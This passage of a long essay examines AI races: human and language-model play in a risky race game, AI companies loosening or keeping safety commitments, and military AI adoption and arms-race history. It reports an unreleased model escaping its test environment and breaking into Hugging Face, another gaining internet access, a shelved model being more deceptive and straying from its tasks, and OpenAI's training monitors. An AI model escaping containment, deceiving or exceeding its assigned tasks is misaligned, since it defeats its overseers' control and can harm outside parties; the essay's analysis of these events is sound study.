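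These rules reward a little unsafe play even when the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always play safe for nine rounds tie and get 59 units each. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins outright and gets 110.4 units, with a 10% chance of losing them, so the expected payoff is about 99 units.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 58% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They had also predicted that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would affect how often they chose unsafe development. Neither prediction held. Players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time at both levels of risk. The rate was 64% when the maximum was 10%, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added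 the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a 60% maximum, so risk may not explain the whole difference.

Players responded more clearly to each other. For example, if a player had a 50% chance of playing unsafe after both had just played safe, that chance would have been about 65% if the rival had played unsafe instead.

The result in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. After a round in which both had played safe, being one step further behind raised an even chance of playing unsafe to about 57%. This was not one of the registered predictions. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). In the same estimates, after a round in which both had played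 unsafe, players who were ahead were slightly more likely than those behind to play unsafe again, possibly because unsafe play is how people get ahead.

The rules also give players who are behind a reason to choose the unsafe option. It always earns 1.4 units more per round, and a player who ends up losing faces no risk of a setback. Someone who has given up on winning should therefore play unsafe every round, even if they have no fear of falling behind.

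### How language models played the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven AI models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Three Google models ranged from 73% to 83%. Each model tended to play similarly from race to race, while people's choices covered almost the whole range.

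The rival's last move was the best predictor of the choices people and Claude Sonnet 5 made, but it barely predicted GPT-5-nano's. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was in last place and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When Pham and colleagues told it that it was running a company for an executive who liked risk, the pattern reversed, to 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

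It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well do better, but a low rate of unsafe play is not good evidence that a model has weighed the risks. If a government asked an AI model for advice on a real race, the answer might depend more on how officials worded the question than on the race itself.

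### What can a £2 prize show about states?

Neither experiment includes a group that played without a rival, so neither can show that competition caused the risk-taking. People might have played unsafe nearly as often alone, since unsafe play paid more in every round.

The game is also a poor match for a long race. Its prize is worth about 50 rounds of ordinary earnings and can be won with a half-step lead, but near-peers in a long race have no such prize within reach. An accident in the game ruins only the winner, while a loss of control over advanced AI could harm everyone. Governments, unlike the players, also have advisers, voters, spies and years to change their minds. The finding that people match a rival's recklessness probably transfers best, because people behave the same way in many other repeated games. It suggests that they might also match a rival's caution if they can see it.

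### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company loosening a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*.

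Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

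An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this commitment ends if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

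This is close to what the theory predicts. The first promise resembles the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is as careful as its lead allows, and the second resembles a player in a trust dilemma. Neither promise requires a delay if several companies are level and at least one is careless or merely secretive, which is the situation one would expect in a long race between close rivals. Anthropic does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

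When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it gave reasons besides competition: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. But Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. According to Firstpost, the company's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

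Critics saw the change as a broken promise. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online essay about the change, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy would bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but to do nothing that would interfere much with its business.

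OpenAI had made a similar but smaller change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

All this is good evidence that competition has made companies less willing to *promise* caution, but weaker evidence that they have become less careful. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause alone, had not yet arisen. Its new policy also added regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Companies had also copied each other's caution earlier, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's first one within months.

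### The argument that regulation helps China

American officials have been more direct about foreign competition. In his letter introducing the White House plan *Winning the Race* (2025), President Trump wrote that global competitors are racing to exploit AI and that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". In a social media post that November, Trump called for a single federal standard in place of 50 sets of state rules and wrote that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". An executive order the next month said that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win the race with adversaries, and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

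In these statements, officials argue against regulation by pointing to China, but the United States might not have regulated AI much more strictly without a Chinese rival. An administration that dislikes regulation in general has other reasons to oppose AI rules, and so do the companies that lobby the administration. The same 2025 plan called for research into controlling AI systems and for testing the most advanced ones for national security risks.

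Warnings about China do not always prevent AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the moratorium's supporters had warned about China. California and New York then passed laws that require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Since 2023, China has also required its own companies to register public chatbots with regulators, mainly to control what the chatbots say.

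### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 shows that competition does not make caution impossible. In August, after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said it had stopped some of its training for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety.

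OpenAI also introduced automated monitoring. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system requires about 20% more computing power for the work it covers. If it covered everything, and if a laboratory has to quadruple its computing power to double its speed, as Gan assumes, research would go about 9% slower, a delay of roughly a month a year. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, since OpenAI monitors only its riskiest work in this way.

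In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During that pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its assigned tasks. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

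Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of these examples, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over its own test results. The two pauses came after models had got out, so they fit the view that competition had led OpenAI to take too few precautions earlier. A company also has selfish reasons to stop after an accident, such as lawsuits and nervous customers. The delays were short. The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

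But OpenAI's closest rivals didn't pause with it. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. OpenAI was still willing to hold back, at least for a few weeks. It later said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

### An accord without a speed limit

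On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent board members make sure problems get fixed. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

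The accord is voluntary, creates no new regulation and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, though Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that the accord mentions no penalties, that companies can apparently choose their own auditors, and that they don't have to publish the findings.

It does show that fierce competitors can agree on common precautions when a government brings them together, but it is harder to say whether this will make anyone more careful. Auditors who report only to the company that hired them cannot reassure its rivals, unlike the outside evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh proposed.

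### Which rival are they afraid of?

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, distinguishes commercial from national competition. It says that competition between companies drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. An American law could relieve the commercial pressure, but relieving the national pressure would probably require some understanding with China.

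Most of the evidence about companies points to pressure from American rivals rather than Chinese ones. Anthropic's promises refer to "competitors" without saying where they are, but its nearest ones are American. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. They would be less likely to emphasise regulation if they mainly feared a Chinese company, which American regulators could not restrain.

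The timing also suggests that fear of China is not the main influence on how careful these companies are. Anthropic dropped its pledge five months before Moonshot's Kimi K3 led some observers to say that China had caught up, and OpenAI's pauses came in the two months after Kimi K3. If fear of China were the main influence, the companies would probably have become less cautious after Kimi K3 rather than before it. But these are only a handful of decisions, and each had other causes.

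Rivalry with China probably has more influence indirectly. Officials cite China when they argue against regulation. Without regulation, no common rule protects careful American companies from careless competitors, and Anthropic named the political climate and the lack of effective regulation among its reasons for retreating. Each step has some support, but nobody has shown how much stricter American rules would be if China were far behind.

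OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of how companies would behave if caution risked giving China the lead. In Gan's example of a rival six months behind, if the leader stopped completely, the rival would close only about 16% of the gap in the first month. OpenAI stopped for less than a month, and other American laboratories kept going. A six-month pause by all American laboratories would be a much better test, but no American company or government has tried one.

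## How does a long rivalry bring AI into armed forces?

A long AI race would give armed forces time to make AI part of how they fight. A company can release a new AI model in weeks and replace it as quickly, but armed forces have to buy a system, connect it to their networks, train people to use it and rewrite their plans around it, which usually takes years. A short race could be over before much of that had happened.

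### How rivalry shortens testing

When a government expects its rival to field a useful AI system soon, each month of waiting seems riskier, so it tests its own system for less time. The armed forces then base training, tactics and later purchases on the system that entered service early. By the time its faults are clear, giving it up would mean retraining whole units and leaving a gap that the rival might exploit.

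Suppose the faults in an untested system would do 100 units of damage on average, and each month of testing removes 15% of the remaining damage. If each month of delay does 2 units of harm, testing is worthwhile for 13 months and leaves 12 units of damage. If the rival's plans raise the harm from delay to 4 units a month, testing is worthwhile for only nine months and leaves 23. If the untested system were twice as dangerous, the government would test it for longer (17 months at the lower harm from delay) but would still stop with about 13 units left. So more dangerous systems get more testing, but the remaining damage depends mainly on how much harm the government expects from delay. That estimate may be wrong if the government has misjudged the rival's plans.

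### Why the number of years matters

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), and those figures often described adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The Pentagon's Replicator programme is an example of slow adoption. In August 2023 officials promised thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Two years later they had hundreds.

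A longer rivalry also leaves more time for testing, which ought to make early deployment less dangerous, but a year of tests is of limited use if the developer replaces the model every few months. Weapons also stay in service far longer than models. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI speeds up progress in submarine detection tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of America's planned Columbia-class missile submarines would face detection methods that its designers had not expected until 50 years after its retirement. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, but planners facing the prospect of such rapid progress may feel they have to commit to AI before they understand it.

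### The American strategy of 2026

In a January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which could mean either that AI does what people intend or that the department's offices agree with each other.

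Hegseth ordered officials to put new models into use within 30 days of their public release. He told them to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. Other orders in the strategy would make early systems harder to replace. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. The department will also choose which AI systems to keep based mainly on how much people use them and how much they help missions, so a popular system could attract more money even if nobody knows how it behaves in rare situations.

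President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, gave more weight to safety. Trump complained that competitors were deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and told agencies to adopt AI faster. But he also required them to test their systems and make sure that people could control them. Agencies had until early October, almost nine months after Hegseth set the 30-day target, to submit standard methods for testing AI.

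Deployment has been slower than the target. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). By September the platform had about half a million "power users", or roughly one in six of the department's three million personnel (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). One official complained that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a commercial model.

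The department is also building permanent institutions around AI. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. The command is meant to fix a purchasing system that could not keep up with technology, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Each service will set up its own branch of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The leaders of these organisations will have budgets and careers to protect, so they are unlikely to recommend using less autonomy.

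### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic allowed the US armed forces to use its Claude models, but its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave the company three days to agree, according to a summary of court documents in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

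OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government first punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Anthropic's refusal therefore affected which company supplied the armed forces more than whether they used AI.

Courts have disagreed about the government's actions against Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that the company had asked that court to reconsider. Both sides made arguments about reliability. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the company's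 view that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

The removal of Claude gives some evidence of how hard it is to withdraw an AI model. On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day limit, Emil Michael, a senior official, said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. Maven, a targeting and intelligence platform, had switched months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael called relying on a single model a mistake.

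This withdrawal was fairly easy because the department was replacing one model with similar ones. Giving up AI for a whole task while a rival kept using it would be much harder. Hegseth's strategy also requires systems with interchangeable parts, which makes a supplier easier to replace but does not reduce reliance on AI itself. Trump's memorandum goes further, directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. This protects troops from losing a tool in battle, but it also removes a supplier's power to stop a use that it considers unsafe. Some senators want the department to monitor the commercial models it uses more closely. A bipartisan bill would direct the defence secretary to create new reporting requirements, along with voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its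 oversight*).

### China's plans for "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese leaders describe three overlapping stages of military modernisation: mechanisation, "informatisation" (linking forces through digital networks) and "intelligentisation" (using AI throughout the armed forces). China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". At the Communist Party's 2022 congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

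Chinese military writers expect AI to help commanders understand the battlefield, direct uncrewed weapons and make decisions faster than an enemy can. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", in which the Chinese army would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American forces and strike them. China's military parades and purchasing notices show what its army wants, but they are weaker evidence that the technology works. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and large underwater drones. The following month, Reuters reported that Chinese military purchasing notices had mentioned DeepSeek's models and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used a DeepSeek model.

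The 2019 white paper accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority and admitted that China's forces lagged far behind the world's best. This kind of fear drives arms races, but China also has internal reasons to want military AI. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and its military newspapers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions in combat. AI that advises commanders might seem to offer a remedy. But the Communist Party insists on controlling the army, which gives it a reason to be wary of machines that act on their own.

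### What is in use, planned or only feared

"Military AI" includes programs that summarise reports as well as weapons that choose targets. The state of deployment differs greatly between the main uses:

| | In use | Planned | Feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision support** | Systems that sort intelligence and suggest targets, such as Maven | American AI agents that help from campaign planning through to strikes; Chinese aids for commanders | Commanders approving attacks they have no means of checking |
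| **Autonomous weapons** | Ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles; drones that steer themselves at the end of their flight | Large swarms; uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted ones | Swarms that hunt people over wide areas without supervision |
| **Cyber operations** | AI that finds software flaws; espionage in which AI does much of the work | AI agents that defend networks or break into them with little human help | An attack that spreads out of control or blinds a rival's command in a crisis |
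| **Nuclear command** | Automated warning sensors; Russia's partly automated retaliation system | AI that helps staff sort warning data | AI that decides to launch |

Decision support and autonomous weapons can be hard to separate. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target that a program suggests has little influence over which targets are attacked. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not require a person to approve every shot. Trump's memorandum ordered an update within 90 days. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

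AI agents already do some of the work in cyber operations that people used to do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of the steps in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The Pentagon now treats AI as a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff (Vincent 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). There is also some reason to fear that an attack could get out of control, since an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test, when nobody had intended it to attack a real company.

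The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the AI before governments use it for military decisions, cyber operations or tasks close to nuclear command. Such tests take time, so a hurried government would be especially tempted to shorten them.

### Nuclear command and the Perimeter system

Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, officially named Perimeter, as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions. It entered service in 1985, when Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles could kill them before they ordered a response.

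In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how the system worked. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while the system checked whether it could still contact the military leadership. If it detected explosions and got no answer, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. The Soviets also considered a version that needed no people, but rejected it.

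Perimeter is an example of early deployment under pressure from a rival. It has also proved hard to give up, since the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. But it may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an unclear warning could wait before launching, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the attack was real.

No government has announced plans to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision, and Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human involvement in November 2026. But Trump's June memorandum cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance", which had barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of nuclear decisions. The published text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons.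 A defence law that Congress passed in 2024 still makes it US policy to require human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A long race could put a follower in that position if it had a small nuclear force and came to fear a first strike. AI could also influence nuclear decisions while people formally remained in charge. People might trust its reading of a warning too much, or an enemy might feed it misleading data.

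### Ukraine and the speed of adaptation

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly two armies can adapt to each other's technology. Operators on both sides steered large numbers of small drones, costing a few hundred dollars each, into targets by radio. Each side learned to jam the other's signals, and drone crews responded by switching frequencies. Russia then flew drones controlled through a long trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, and Ukraine copied them.

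Another solution was software that locks on to a target and steers the drone through the last part of its flight, after jamming has cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. With that improvement, a hit takes one or two drones on average instead of five to ten.

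In the war between Russia and Ukraine, autonomy spread because it solved a practical problem, and the operator usually still chose the target. Few advantages lasted long, since each side could examine the other's wrecked drones and copy what worked. This supports the view that evenly matched rivals can keep adapting for years without either winning, though the AI both sides used was far simpler than frontier systems.

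A Ukrainian crew could find out within days that a guidance program did not work and stop using it. The United States and China would be arming but not fighting, so they would have to guess what works, and a flawed system bought for a war over Taiwan might seem fine for ten years.

### Is rivalry really the cause?

Much military AI would exist without a contest between great powers. Armed forces have vast amounts of paperwork, and GenAI.mil helps with it much as a chatbot helps an insurance company. A cheap drone that can destroy a tank appeals to any army with a limited budget, and uncrewed systems help armies that are short of recruits. Small drones threaten soldiers in many conflicts that do not involve China, and Hegseth has shortened approvals for buying weapons to counter them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

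Even cuts to testing can have causes other than rivalry. In May 2025 Hegseth cut about half the staff of the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, arguing mainly that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The administration's dislike of bureaucracy, which also shapes its policy on civilian AI, would probably have led to some cuts even without a Chinese rival.

Rivalry explains some programmes better than others. Officials justified Replicator by pointing to China, and it is hard to see why the United States would want large drone swarms for the Pacific without that rivalry. Rivalry also helps to explain the demand for each new model within a month, which would make little sense if nobody else were improving. But Hegseth wrote that America must build on its lead, so he was not reacting to evidence that it had fallen behind. Overall, rivalry seems to have more effect on when armed forces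 deploy AI, and how much risk officials accept, than on whether armed forces adopt it.

### Would armed forces hold back on their own?

Armed forces have a strong reason to be careful, because unreliable weapons kill people on their own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. Commanders are also responsible for what their weapons do, and few commanders want a weapon that might act against orders.

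Long habits of testing and review slow adoption further. When the Pentagon moved its AI office from the top leadership into its research branch, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argued that the armed forces would take the change as a sign that AI was not ready. The delays to Replicator and ChatGPT also suggest that a secretary's order to hurry does not quickly change a huge organisation.

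This caution is a serious reason to doubt that rivalry leads straight to reckless deployment. However, the Patriot's accidents happened after years in service, and the army modified it and kept using it. Caution also works best against faults that appear in training, such as a drone that turns back towards its own operators. A program that exaggerates threats only when two nuclear powers are close to war might pass every exercise, and commanders would have no reason to distrust it until a real crisis.

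## Do long arms races lead to repeated crises and war?

A fault that stays hidden in exercises does the most harm when the rivals come close to war, so the danger from such faults depends largely on how often arms races lead to crises and how often those crises become wars. Political scientists have tried to measure this by counting the disputes that have occurred since 1816, but they have argued for decades about how to count them.

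### How often do disputes between racing states become wars?

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, it estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing, multiplied the two rates, and counted a high product as an arms race. Disputes that followed an arms race nearly always became wars, and other disputes hardly ever did.

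Critics objected to both the index and the list of disputes. Multiplying the rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. If one state's spending grows by 25% a year and its rival's by 4%, the product is 100, the same as if both were growing by 10%. Wallace also counted the world wars many times by treating each pair of enemies as a separate dispute. A war with three major powers on each side could count as nine disputes. One of the cases was the Soviet attack on Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was almost over.

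Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, recoded the disputes and found no clear link between mutual build-ups and war. Only 25% of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars were not preceded by a mutual build-up.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) compared several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes, and found a link between arms races and escalation whichever ones she used. Leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. Many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending peacefully were followed by war between the same countries within five years.

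One comparison from each researcher shows how far apart they were:

| Disputes that became wars | After an arms race | Without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as Diehl's about 30% of the time, but a gap as large as Sample's only about three times in 10,000. These odds assume that the disputes are independent, which isn't quite true when several belong to the same war. In newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rival states, which use a provisional measure of build-ups, the figures are 21% and 8%.

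The link therefore seems real, but much weaker than Wallace thought. In Sample's comparison, about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

### Does hostility cause both the race and the war?

States that are hostile to each other are more likely to arm and also more likely to fight. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998), a reply to Sample, called for research into whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if, for example, new weapons made each side fear a first strike. It would be indirect if an arms race strengthened hardliners at home, who then led their country into war. It would be spurious if hostility caused both the race and the war, in which case ending the race would not prevent the war.

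Hostility alone could produce figures much like Sample's. Suppose there are 100 disputes between bitter enemies, 80 of which follow an arms race, and 300 between milder rivals, 15 of which follow an arms race. Suppose also that 30% of the disputes between bitter enemies become wars and 5% of the others do, whether or not the states were racing. Then 26% of the disputes that follow an arms race become wars, compared with 7% of the rest, even though the arms races have no effect.

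Studies that start from a list of disputes also miss any that an arms race prevented. For example, 100 pairs of racing states might have 10 disputes and three wars between them, while 100 similar pairs that are not racing have 50 disputes and five wars. Disputes between the racing states would be three times as likely to end in war, even though those states fought fewer wars.

*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoided this problem by identifying arms races first, whether or not a dispute followed. It covered "strategic rivals", states that see each other as military threats, from 1816 to 1993. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than rivals that were not. The link held in a further statistical test designed to allow for hostility that causes both arms races and conflict. This is good evidence against the idea that arms races usually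 keep the peace, but weaker evidence that they cause war, because hostility is hard to measure and states may arm fastest when they already expect to fight.

An article in War on the Rocks argues instead that arms races do not cause war, and that every war that followed a build-up happened because the side attacked was weak. On this view, American caution about arming could tempt China to seize Taiwan or its outlying islands before anyone could respond. The claim about every war is too strong, since Japan attacked the United States in 1941 knowing that American industry was far larger, partly because it expected to fall further behind. But the concern about weakness is fair, and the statistics can't settle it because they don't show what would have happened if one side had stopped arming and the other had not.

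### Rivals who meet in crisis after crisis

In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz identified 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classified 63 as "enduring", meaning that the two states had at least six military disputes over at least 20 years. Examples include the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan. Goertz and a co-author found that more than half of all wars between states since 1816 took place within enduring rivalries. Pairs of states in the most extreme of these rivalries were almost eight times as likely to go to war as pairs in an isolated conflict.

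Much of that difference could reflect the number of disputes. If each dispute had an 8% chance of becoming a war, a pair of states with six disputes would have a 39% chance of at least one war, almost five times the chance for a pair with one dispute. Repeated crises therefore raise the risk of war even if the rivals never become more aggressive.

States may also become more aggressive from one crisis to the next. Leng (1983), in *When Will They Ever Learn?*, studied six pairs of states with roughly equal military power that had each gone through three crises in a row. States that had failed in one crisis tended to use more threats and force in the next. Leng had expected this because governments tend to blame a failure on not having shown enough power and resolve, and to repeat whatever worked last time. One side's success is often the other's failure, so at least one side is likely to be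 more coercive in the next crisis.

Before the First World War, Russia behaved much as this theory predicts. In 1909 it gave way to a German ultimatum over Austria's annexation of Bosnia. It then rebuilt its army, and in 1914 its leaders were determined not to give way again. Leng (1988) used game theory in *Crisis Learning Games* to explain why a more coercive strategy is likely to have unwanted consequences for the state.

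Leng studied only six pairs of states, each with three crises, so each pair shows only two changes from one crisis to the next. Choosing pairs with three crises also left out any that learned to avoid crises after one or two. Diehl and Goertz describe a different pattern, in which a rivalry forms quickly, stays about equally hostile for a long time, and usually ends after a great shock such as a world war or a revolution. If an AI race followed this pattern, a longer race would bring more crises, but the later ones would not necessarily be worse.

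### The naval race that eased before the war

Germany began building a large battle fleet under navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made all existing battleships out of date, including Britain's own. This wiped out much of Britain's lead and gave Germany a chance to catch up. After a public scare about German shipbuilding in 1909, Britain ordered eight large warships in one year.

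By 1913 the competition had eased. Germany had cut the number of large warships it started each year from four to two or three, and was giving priority to its army. That February, Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a British advantage of 16 to 10. Britain and Germany also worked together to contain two wars in the Balkans. In June 1914, when an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo, British warships were on a friendly visit to the German port of Kiel.

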